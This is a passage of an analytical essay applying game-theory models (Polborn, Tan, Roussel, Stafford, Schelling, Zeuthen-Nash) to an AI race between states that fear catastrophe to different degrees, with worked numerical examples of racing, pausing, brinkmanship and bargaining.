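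Polborn considers a case where the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. With two players and α = 2, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is π/(2(1 + π)), where π is the boldest player's value. Raising π from 0.1 to 1 increases the risk from about 4.5% to 25%. The boldest player's chance of winning, if everyone survives, stays at one half because its rival loosens its restrictions by just as much.

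The running example falls between these cases. If State L were as afraid as State H, the risk would be 4.5%. With its actual perceived cost of 2, the risk is 16.7%. With winning worth 1, as before, State L's payoff drops from 0.39 at the lower risk to 0.08 at the higher one, and State H's drops from 0.02 to −1.25. State L would do much better if it could convince State H that it would be as careful as State H wants to be, since State H would then not want to go further.

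These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but there are worse ones. In one, both players drop all restrictions, and neither can gain by restoring some. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in treating the safest equilibrium as the one players would naturally settle on, which seems optimistic for two governments that distrust each other. Even the safest equilibrium can be very dangerous if a small lead is decisive. With α at 30, two players who both consider catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good would still accept a risk of about 42%.

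Players in Polborn's model loosen their restrictions at no cost, but racing to build advanced AI is expensive. He suggests that if loosening restrictions were costly, players who valued winning much less might stay behind. That would not give State H more reason to yield than State L if the two value the prize equally and differ only in how much they dread catastrophe. The risk is the same whether or not the state that is behind tries to catch up, so that state only weighs a better chance of the prize against the money it would have to spend. If the expense kept State H behind, it would also keep State L behind in the same position.

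### Tan's cancellation result

The economist David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the last stage of a race, when both sides are close to deploying an AGI. A state must decide whether to deploy first or let its rival do it. Tan first published the model in 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI to whoever deploys it, I the cost of the investment, D the harm that each state suffers in a catastrophe, and *s* the probability that the system is safe. In the case that most concerns Tan, the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first, the leader, expects

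*s*V − (1 − *s*)D − I,

and the other state, the follower, expects

−(1 − *s*)D.

The follower gets no prize and has made no investment, but it still suffers the catastrophe. Subtracting its payoff from the leader's leaves *s*V − I, because the two catastrophe terms are identical and cancel. A state therefore prefers to go first whenever V is above I/*s*, regardless of the size of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

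D still affects whether a leader expects to gain by deploying, because the break-even value of V, [I + (1 − *s*)D]/*s*, rises with D. If V is above the trigger but below this break-even point, a state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more by letting its rival go first. This range is called the "suicide region", and it widens as catastrophe gets worse.

Tan gives both states the same D, but the cancellation works for each state separately, so it also holds when their fears differ. If I is 0.1, *s* is 0.9, and D is 2 for State L and 10 for State H, both states have the same trigger, about 0.11. The break-even point is 0.33 for State L and 1.22 for State H. With a prize worth 1, the payoffs are as follows.

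| | Deploys first | Rival deploys first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State L** | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| **State H** | −0.2 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only State H is in the suicide region, but both states gain the same amount by going first. State H's greater fear of catastrophe makes the race worse for it but doesn't weaken its incentive to win.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire survives. If waiting were equally safe here, the follower would get 0 and the catastrophe term would stay in the comparison. State L would then deploy if the prize were worth more than 0.33, and State H if it were worth more than 1.22. With a prize worth 1, State L would deploy and State H would yield.

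The comparison behind the cancellation is weak because it omits the possibility that neither state deploys yet. It considers only whether a state or its rival deploys now, with the same chance of safety, *s*. In Tan's own model, *s* rises with the time spent on safety research, so both states would be safer if both delayed. A state that could count on its rival to wait would have good reason to care about D. Tan partly accepts this, saying that if reliable monitoring showed a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leading state could go back to weighing costs and benefits, though he expects a sprint once the rival gets close. He also distinguishes his result from RAND's because Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start a race, while he studies one already under way.

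During such a respite, lower fear shortens the leading state's wait. With a secure lead, State L would deploy once the prize was worth 0.33, while State H would wait until it was worth 1.22. The state behind cannot influence how long the leader waits.

### Trusting one's own system more

The cancellation also requires both states to expect the same chance of safety no matter which one deploys. Tan doubts they would, since people who build AI tend to think they are more careful than their rivals. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk's case for starting another AI company, xAI.

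If a state thinks that its own system is safe with probability *s*own and its rival's with probability *s*rival, its gain from going first becomes

*s*own × V − I + D(*s*own − *s*rival).

The catastrophe term no longer cancels, but it pushes a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's towards racing, and it pushes harder the more that state fears catastrophe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If each state gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 88%, the premium is 0.04 for State L and 0.2 for State H. State H's premium exceeds the investment of 0.1, so it would want to deploy first even if the prize were worthless. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited disaster, which many people hope would act as a warning, could speed up the race by raising both states' estimates of D.

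The formula also covers the case where each state thinks its rival's system is safer than its own, which Tan doesn't discuss. Suppose each state gives its own system an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's 95%. With a prize worth 1, going first gains 0.75 before the last term. That term subtracts 10 × 0.1 = 1 for State H, so it would let State L go first. It subtracts only 0.2 for State L, which would still want to deploy. So fear can make State H yield if it thinks its rival's engineers are clearly better at safety than its own. Few governments seem likely to believe that, and State H has a particular reason not to, because a state that worries less about catastrophe will probably spend less on preventing it.

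### When two racers are more dangerous than one

Everywhere else in these models, State H keeps racing because its participation adds no danger. The forum post assumes that the first superintelligent AI can block any later one. This assumption is least convincing in a close race, where the loser's system might be running before the winner's could block it.

Suppose instead that each state's AI has its own 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the other's. The joint risk is then 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so a second racer adds nine percentage points. Under the condition for yielding given earlier, State H yields because its expected loss of 0.9 exceeds the value of its chance of victory, about 0.4. State L, whose expected loss would be only 0.18, races alone and gets 0.7 again.

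This result requires much less than full independence. With the solo risk at 10%, State H yields if a second racer adds more than about 4.3 percentage points, while State L yields only if it adds more than 18. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. With the costs of 1 and 5 used above, State H would yield if two were more than 40% more dangerous than one, and State L only if they were more than three times as dangerous. Nobody knows the real figure, but a 40% increase doesn't seem far-fetched.

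A second racer can also add danger by changing the first one's behavior. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that most of the risks are already present when only an adversary is racing, but point out that a country's own actions affect how likely its adversary is to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

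*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a related effect among companies. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of doom. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, going beyond two players generally made the race safer, because a small lead was less likely to beat everyone. In the newer model, a single firm still has little reason to drop out. Above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and try to win.

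In Polborn's earlier model, players can tighten their restrictions but can't withdraw. Allowing withdrawal would change the result greatly, because a lone developer has nobody to outcompete and so no reason to take any risk. If State H could withdraw publicly and permanently before State L chose its level of restrictions, the risk would fall from 16.7% to zero. State H would get 0 instead of −1.25, and State L would win a safe prize worth 1. State H couldn't drive State L out in the same way, because State L expects 0.08 from staying in and 0 from leaving.

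So State L, which gained nothing from its boldness before, now wins completely under the same payoffs. But this requires State L to believe that State H has withdrawn. If State L suspected that State H was still working in secret, it would keep its own restrictions loose, and State H would have given up the race without becoming any safer.

Even when only the most advanced AI creates danger, a state that is ahead can reduce the danger by yielding. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. As in the models above, a firm that is behind adds no danger by racing. But the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because safety research catches up while the other firm is still behind.

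The model's results depend on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give endless racing the same value it has in the model. In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep pace with safety. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing briefly to the speed of safety research, even if its rival never slowed down. At 0.9, a leader that keeps to that speed until its rival catches up gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing on.

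In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster and both face the same hazard, so the model doesn't directly cover unequal fear. Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to competition between the United States and China. If it does, State H's fear could make it slow down while it was ahead, which would let State L catch up. Once State H was behind, its fear would give it no reason to stop. Lasting restraint would still depend on State L, because both states would have to prefer pacing to a mutual race. It would also depend on how quickly each state could see what the other was doing. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems for a while before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

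## A moratorium game with unequal fear

In most of the race games above, State H keeps racing because dropping out wouldn't make it safer. Roussel and colleagues designed a game in which pausing slightly reduces the danger. They use it to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. They expect unequal beliefs about C to matter but leave them to future work, so the results for unequal fear below are an extension that applies their formulas to each state separately.

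### How the game works

Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. "Pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to stopping, since one state eventually wins even if both pause. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more.

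The winner depends on capability and luck. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in things like computing power and research. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overcome that lead. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

When σ is close to zero, the slightest lead decides the race, and when σ is large, each state's chance of winning is close to 50%. Racing against a paused rival has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's capability. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing while its rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

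The last quantity is the winner's advantage, W. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, which is nothing if W is 1. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − W) − (1 − *r*)C],

where *s* is the chance that its own AI would be safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

### Two thresholds

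Suppose the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below 1.59.

If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of a safe win. The rival wins the other 82% of the time, with a 15% chance of catastrophe when it does. Pausing is therefore worth 0.182 − 0.123C, while joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. With unrounded values, pausing is better only if C is above 8.86.

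The second threshold is so much higher because pausing while a rival races reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly but greatly lowers a state's expected gain. The risk is 12.3% if one state races and 15% if both do, so pausing lowers it by only 2.7 percentage points. Meanwhile, the value of the pausing state's chance at the prize falls from 0.425 to 0.182.

Chicken never arises in this game. A state with chicken preferences would race if its rival paused and pause if its rival raced. Its perceived cost would therefore have to be below the first threshold and above the second. This is impossible because the second threshold is lower than the first only when both are negative, and perceived costs are never negative.

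### The four "worlds"

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". When two states are level and perceive the same cost, that cost determines which world they are in. Below 1.59 they are in "Preemption", where both race. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in "Trust", where both will pause or both will race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 8.86 they are in "Safe Harmony", where both pause.

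In the fourth world, "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This can't happen between level states with equal fear, because they have identical thresholds. With σ at 0.1, Subversion requires a lead of more than 0.13, enough to give the frontrunner a 79% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the lead is 0.2, Subversion occurs when both states' perceived cost is between 1.35 and 3.56. The frontrunner is willing to pause because it would still win 62% of the time against a racing laggard. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

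### Unequal fear between level states

Unequal fear can produce the same pattern even when the two states are equally capable. The table gives the outcomes for four pairs of perceived costs, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before.

| State L's cost | State H's cost | Equilibrium | State L's payoff | State H's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | State L races, State H pauses | 0.57 | −1.04 |
| 1 | 5 | Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 |
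| 2 | 5 | Both pause or both race | 0.5 or 0.125 | 0.5 or −0.325 |
| 2 | 10 | Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |

State L benefits only in the case where it perceives the cost of catastrophe as 1 and State H perceives it as 10. State L's perceived cost has to be below 1.59, or it would rather pause, and State H's has to be above 8.86, or it would join the race. State L gains only 0.07 over the 0.5 it would get from a mutual pause, while State H ends up 1.54 worse off. If State H is right about how bad a catastrophe would be, State L's true payoff is −0.53.

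Even when State H's loss from a catastrophe is 5, five times State L's, State H doesn't yield. It would pause if State L did, but because State L races, State H races too, and State L gets 0.275. As in RAND's game, State L would do better by publicly committing to hold back, because State H would then pause and both states would get 0.5.

State L could also gain by hiding how little it fears catastrophe. When State H's cost is 5, it races only if it thinks State L is more than 80% likely to race. If State H wrongly expected State L to pause, it would pause as well, and State L would get 0.57. In chicken, State L wanted its rival to know how little it feared a crash, but here that knowledge makes State H race. Roussel and colleagues suspected that it would matter how much each state knows about the other's beliefs, and in this case it decides the outcome. When State H's cost is 10, it pauses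 whatever it believes about State L.

In the running example, where the costs are 2 for State L and 10 for State H, State H's fear helps both states. State H would pause even if State L raced, so State L can count on it to pause, and State L is cautious enough to pause in that case. If State H's cost were 5, each state might race for fear that the other would.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perceived costs are rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people think. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes, much of it from the United States and Britain. When fear is unequal, the outcome depends on whose fear rises. If State L's cost rises from 1 to 2 while State H's is 10, both states would pause. But if State H's cost rises from 5 to 10 while State L's stays at 1, a mutual race would become a win for State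 L.

### How luck, the prize and the risk change the result

More uncertainty about who will win makes State H more willing to yield, but it also makes racing less attractive to State L. The next table shows both effects for level states with W = 1. Its last column gives the most State L could gain over a mutual pause, reached when its perceived cost is zero.

| σ | Paused state's chance of beating a racer | State L races alone if its cost is below | State H yields if its cost is above | State L's largest possible gain |
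|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.17 | 53.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.76 | 2.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

At 0.05, both states in the running example race, because State L's cost of 2 is now low enough for it to race and State H's cost of 10 is far too low for it to yield. Above about 0.42, no state with a positive perceived cost would race against a paused rival.

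The paused state's chances of winning, shown in their own column, explain most of this. Pausing makes State H safer only because State H might still win, and its own AI would then be safe. As that chance shrinks, the game gets closer to RAND's, where one country accelerating is enough to endanger both. If pausing meant stopping completely, so that a lone racer was certain to win, the extra risk would be zero and State H would never yield.

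The winner's advantage, W, has a simpler effect. If W is 0.7, a safe loser gets 0.3, so the states gain less by winning. The thresholds fall to 0.81 for State L and 5.91 for State H. This is equivalent to leaving W at 1 and making both states more afraid. If payoffs are rescaled so that a safe loss is worth 0 again, a C of 1 becomes 1.86, a C of 10 becomes 14.7, and the original thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86 apply. State L, with a C of 1, raced when the winner took everything but now pauses.

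In the model, a racer's boost in capability equals the amount of safety it gives up, so a riskier race is also a faster one. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, a paused state would beat a racer only 5% of the time, and State H would yield only if its cost were above 21. If racing carried a 5% risk, State H would yield at a cost above 5.2 and State L would race at a cost below 2.9. The running example falls within those limits, so State L would race and State H would pause. State L would get 0.53, a gain of only 0.03. Doubling the risk of racing from 15% to 30% therefore makes the more fearful state less willing to stay out. This seems odd, and it happens only because the model ties speed so tightly to risk.

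### Leading or lagging

Capability gaps have a larger effect. The trailing state has less to lose by racing because its share of a mutual pause is small, and the leading state has less to gain. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds change as follows. The last column uses the running example's costs of 2 and 10.

| State L's position | State L's chance if both pause | State L races alone if its cost is below | State H yields if its cost is above | State L's payoff in the running example |
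|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind by 0.2 | 12% | 3.56 | 1.35 | 0.21 by racing alone |
| Behind by 0.1 | 27% | 2.79 | 4.31 | 0.34 by racing alone |
| Level | 50% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 0.5, as both pause |
| Ahead by 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 13.4 | 0.73 if both pause, 0.32 if both race |
| Ahead by 0.2 | 88% | Never | 16.4 | 0.88, as both pause |

State L gains the most from its lower fear when it is behind. With a deficit of 0.1, it races, State H gives way, and State L gets 0.34 instead of the 0.27 it would get from a mutual pause. With a lead of 0.1, State L would not want to race against a paused rival, and if it did race, State H would race too. State L is still better off ahead as long as both states pause, because its lead alone then gives it 0.73.

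There are exceptions, where State L would be better off with a weaker AI programme than with an equal one. When the costs are 1 and 5 and the states are level, both race and State L gets 0.275. If State L is behind by 0.1, State H's cost of 5 is above the new threshold of 4.31, so State H pauses and State L gets 0.44.

Position can also outweigh fear. Suppose State L leads by 0.2 with a cost of 2, and State H's cost is 3. State H races because its cost is below the laggard's threshold of 3.56, while State L pauses because its cost is above the frontrunner's threshold of 1.35. The less fearful state gives way and gets 0.51 instead of 0.88. So if a laggard races while a frontrunner holds back, an observer can't conclude that the laggard is less afraid.

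An experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. People who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the main effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). An unsafe choice also endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment can't show whether a leader would yield to avoid a shared disaster.

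Roussel and colleagues' game may exaggerate what a frontrunner gives up by pausing, because each player chooses only once. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic model, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and both then keep pace with safety research, so the leader gives up its lead in exchange for lasting restraint.

### Other models of unequal racers

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied leaders and laggards in more detail. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of causing a disaster that harms both. Each state has a reason to wait because it can deploy the technology without risk once it has mastered it.

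In this model, winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the states. If the payoffs are rescaled so that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, an enmity of *e* becomes a perceived disaster cost of 1/*e* − 1. State L's cost of 2 corresponds to an enmity of 0.33, and State H's cost of 10 to an enmity of 0.09. High enmity and low fear of catastrophe are therefore mathematically equivalent, because both mean that disaster isn't much worse than defeat.

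Stafford and colleagues assume that both states have the same enmity toward each other. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard gambles on deploying early. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance at less risk. When enmity is low or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. This fits the finding that State L has most reason to race when it is behind, though the model doesn't show how State L would fare against a more fearful leader.

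The two models disagree about how a laggard behaves when it is very far behind. In Roussel and colleagues' game, it becomes more willing to race, because a racer causes a catastrophe only if it wins, and the laggard almost never would. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a failed attempt can still end in disaster, so a state with little chance of winning stops racing. Stafford and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a system doesn't have to be the best in the world to escape control. If it is right, State L's advantage as a laggard would disappear once it fell too far behind.

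The two models also differ in how the leader responds to a reckless laggard. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader pauses if it is afraid enough. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader sometimes takes more risk itself, in order to win before the laggard causes a disaster. State H would have an especially strong reason to take that risk, because it has the most to lose from a laggard's mistake.

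Safety research can backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model, because states are tempted to deploy a safer technology sooner. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if that carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and they hold back more as the risk rises above that. Similarly, in the running example with the states level, cutting the risk of racing from 15% to 5% led State L to race instead of pause, which raised the overall chance of catastrophe from zero to 3.1%.

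Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow unequal fear in an extension of their model. They use the same kind of contest as Roussel and colleagues but let each state choose any level of safety. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. A democracy facing an autocracy that chooses low safety then chooses less safety itself than it would against another democracy. So the more fearful state partly follows its rival, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' game it would either pause completely or race at full speed.

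That response would reduce what State L gains from racing, and real governments have intermediate options. But Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9 in many of their simulations, which makes a disaster only slightly worse than losing. A state that fears catastrophe as much as State H does might respond differently.

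## Schelling's contest in risk-taking and the terms of a settlement

In most of the games so far, a state has two choices and racing carries a fixed danger. A government might instead raise the danger a little at a time and watch how its rival reacts. Thomas Schelling built his theory of nuclear crises on that possibility. Fearing catastrophe less is a far more reliable advantage in this kind of contest than in chicken. Neither Schelling nor the bargaining theorists discussed below were writing about AI, so the figures for State L and State H come from extending their formulas to it.

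### Threats that leave something to chance

In chicken, State H couldn't credibly threaten to race regardless. Two nuclear powers have the same problem, because neither can credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it too. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks why the two arsenals don't cancel each other out.

Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never choose a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely, such as sending troops into a disputed area. The threat can work if the rival believes that a false alarm, a panic or a muddled order might start the war, even if it doesn't believe that anyone would start one on purpose.

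In one of Schelling's examples, a person in a rowing boat wants a companion to row. Threatening to tip the boat and drown them both isn't believable, but rocking it is persuasive. In another example, a driver held at gunpoint by a hitchhiker speeds up until a crash becomes a real possibility, then demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The driver can only make this threat by starting to carry it out, and it works only if the danger rises gradually. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

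Schelling also worked out how big such a threat should be. Suppose the rival gets 1 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, 0 if it complies, and −X if disaster follows. At a probability of disaster π, defiance is worth (1 − π) − πX, which is less than 0 when

π > 1/(1 + X).

When X is 10, State L has to threaten State H with a risk of just over 9%, while State H has to threaten State L with a risk of more than 33%. Any risk beyond that is unnecessary if the state making the threat has judged its rival correctly.

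The threat might fail anyway, perhaps because the rival misunderstands it or has already committed itself. Let P be the probability of failure and Y the threatener's own loss in a disaster. If success is worth 1 and defiance without disaster is worth 0, the threat is worth 1 − P − PπY. At the smallest effective π, State L gains from making a threat if the chance of failure is below 85%, while State H gains only if it is below 23%. If both could threaten only certain disaster, the limits would be 33% and 9%. Threatening a smaller risk therefore helps both states, but State L can tolerate a much higher chance of failure.

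### Rocking the boat in an AI race

A government in an AI race could raise the shared danger by shortening safety tests, deploying new systems sooner or letting AI agents do more research unsupervised. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition over autonomous weapons already creates pressure to cut corners on testing and oversight. This pressure is a side effect of rivalry rather than a deliberate tactic, but Schelling pointed out that this kind of threat can exist whether or not anyone intends it. An AI standoff could also carry the original nuclear danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists a conflict that might turn nuclear as one of its three risks.

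Schelling thought that deliberate risk-taking suited the side in danger of losing a limited war, because that side couldn't count on winning locally. A state behind in AI is in a similar position, and in the moratorium game State L gained most from fearing catastrophe less when it was behind.

In other ways an AI race is poorly suited to brinkmanship. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that would start a war with a fixed daily probability, known exactly to the Russians. In an AI race, nobody can put a number on the risk. A foreign government may not notice that a laboratory has dropped two weeks of testing, and if it does, it may not agree that the testing mattered.

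Rocking a boat also doesn't bring anyone closer to shore, whereas a developer that skips tests may finish sooner. State L might therefore cut corners only to gain speed, and State H might speed up to avoid being beaten. If State L instead cut corners to pressure State H to concede, State H might mistake this for ordinary racing and respond the same way.

The danger also has to fall when the rival gives way, but a dangerous AI system that has already been released doesn't become safe because State H concedes. If some fraction of the threatened danger remains even after the rival complies, the rival has less reason to comply and the threat is riskier for the state making it. State L still gains from making a threat if less than 85% of the danger would remain, but State H gains only if less than 23% would. If all of it would remain, as in RAND's game, no threat works.

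A run of good luck can mislead both sides. As Schelling observed, a person who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe. *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, a study of how Washington responded to Russian nuclear threats, warns that leaders can become overconfident when a series of small steps provokes no reaction. A government that had repeatedly cut corners on AI safety without a disaster might likewise become less afraid without good reason.

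### Critical risk

The 9% and 33% from Schelling's formula are the two states' critical risks, the highest probability of catastrophe each would accept rather than concede. The term goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's work on threats, and Glenn Snyder applied it to both sides of an international crisis. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, describes a game in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener then accepts the result or punishes. The victim's critical risk is the chance of punishment at which resisting and complying are equally attractive.

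Powell calls this quantity resolve and gives a more general formula. If prevailing is worth *w*, submitting costs *s* and disaster costs *d*, a state's resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). With winning worth 1 and conceding worth 0, this becomes Schelling's 1/(1 + C). If the standoff added a 1% risk each week (Schelling's illustrative rate), State H would accept nine weeks in exchange for certain victory and State L would accept forty.

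If both states know these figures, no contest takes place. Suppose State H plans to hold out until the risk reaches 9%. Outlasting it would be worth 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.73 to State L, so State L would hold out for longer. To outlast State L, State H would have to accept a risk above 33%, which would leave it with less than −2.6. State H therefore does best to concede before the standoff has created any danger. Powell reaches the same conclusion for any two states that know which of them is more resolute, even if they don't know the exact figures.

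State L therefore wins the whole prize without running any of the risk it was willing to run. Its leaders don't have to be reckless. Powell complains that scholars have often treated leaders' reluctance to take risks as evidence against brinkmanship, when the theory only requires leaders to be more reluctant to back down than to take risks.

In chicken, State H could still win if State L was certain that State H would race. That certainty is much harder to create in a contest in risk-taking, because State H would have to convince State L that it would keep going past 9%, and a state that reasons as State H does would stop there.

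But this advantage, like the one risk dominance gave State L in chicken, is total however small the difference in fear. If State L's perceived cost were 9.9 and State H's 10, their critical risks would be 9.17% and 9.09%, and State H would still have to concede everything. With a gap that small, each state might believe it was the less fearful one. Both would then stand firm, and the risk could reach about 9% before State H gave up.

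Even a large gap might not be obvious to the governments. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* cites evidence that leaders sometimes discover their own preferences only by acting. The political scientist Rose McDermott and her coauthors argue that emotions can bring chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that a cost-benefit calculation would miss. Ellsberg thought payoffs were too subjective for logic to settle such contests, and called successful blackmail an art. Two of his four techniques for the blackmailer were to appear irrational and to leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, and State H could try either. Powell's earlier paper *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) uses a model in which each side is unsure about the other to criticise the common conclusion that the more resolute state will prevail.

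State H may also have a reason to be the more resolute of the two. So far conceding has been safe, but the winner of the standoff still has to build its AI, which could cause a catastrophe. If both states expect a further 10% risk no matter who builds it, the critical risks don't change, because that danger is the same after winning as after conceding. But State H may well distrust the engineers of a rival that worries less about catastrophe. Suppose it thinks its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and State L's a 40% chance. Winning is then worth −0.1 to State H and conceding −4, so Powell's formula gives it a critical risk of 3.9/9.9, or 39%.

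State H would now outlast a State L that considered the two systems equally safe, since State L's critical risk would still be 33%. State H has this advantage whenever it puts the danger from State L's system above about 34%. As with Tan's saviour premium, a greater fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to fight for control of the technology. So State L can rely on its lower fear only if State H doesn't think losing the contest is likely to end in disaster.

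### Dividing the prize

Brinkmanship as described so far is all or nothing, but governments can also negotiate. They might share the income from advanced AI, divide the computing power, or build the AI jointly and bargain over who controls it. If something can't be split, they could agree to a lottery instead, such as one that gives one state a 70% chance of being the sole builder.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a theory of such bargaining in 1930. Each side has made a demand, and each asks how large a risk of breakdown it would accept by insisting on its own demand instead of taking the other's offer. Zeuthen's rule is that the side with the lower critical risk makes the next concession. If State L demands a share *x*, State H offers it *y*, and State L expects *d* if the talks fail, State L's critical risk is

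(*x* − *y*)/(*x* − *d*).

The earlier formula is a special case in which a state demands everything, its rival offers nothing and a breakdown means catastrophe.

Suppose that a breakdown means a race between equally capable states, with a 5% chance of catastrophe. The race is worth 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.375 to State L and 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.025 to State H. State L demands 80% of the prize, and State H offers it 50%. If State L insists on its demand, it gains 0.3 over the offer if State H yields, but a breakdown leaves it 0.425 worse off than if State H had yielded. State L would therefore accept up to a 0.3/0.425, or 71%, risk of breakdown. State H would accept only up to 0.3/0.525, or 57%, so it concedes.

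If State H raises its offer to 65%, State L's critical risk falls to 35% and State H's to 40%, so it is State L's turn to concede. The two positions converge on a 70% share for State L.

In 1956 John Harsanyi showed that Zeuthen's process leads to the solution John Nash had proposed in 1950. Nash listed properties that a reasonable agreement should have, such as treating identical bargainers identically and leaving no other agreement that would be better for both sides. He proved that only one rule satisfies them all, which is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the no-agreement outcome. In Zeuthen's process, the side whose proposal has the smaller product must always concede, so the concessions raise the product to its maximum.

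When failure to agree means a race with catastrophe probability *q*, Nash's rule gives State L a share of

0.5 + *q* × (State H's C − State L's C)/2.

With costs of 2 and 10, this is 0.5 + 4*q*.

| Chance of catastrophe if talks fail | Race is worth to State L | Race is worth to State H | State L's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.475 | 0.395 | 54% |
| 5% | 0.375 | −0.025 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.55 | 90% |
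| 12.5% | 0.19 | −0.81 | 100% |

In every row, State L does worse by racing than it would with an even split. It gets the better deal because State H would lose more from a race. Above 12.5%, State H gets nothing but still prefers that to a race.

The terms of a settlement change gradually with the two states' perceived costs, without the abrupt jump that makes brinkmanship so sensitive. If those costs were 9.9 and 10, a 5% risk would give State L 50.25% of the prize, so a small mistake about which state is more afraid would change the division very little.

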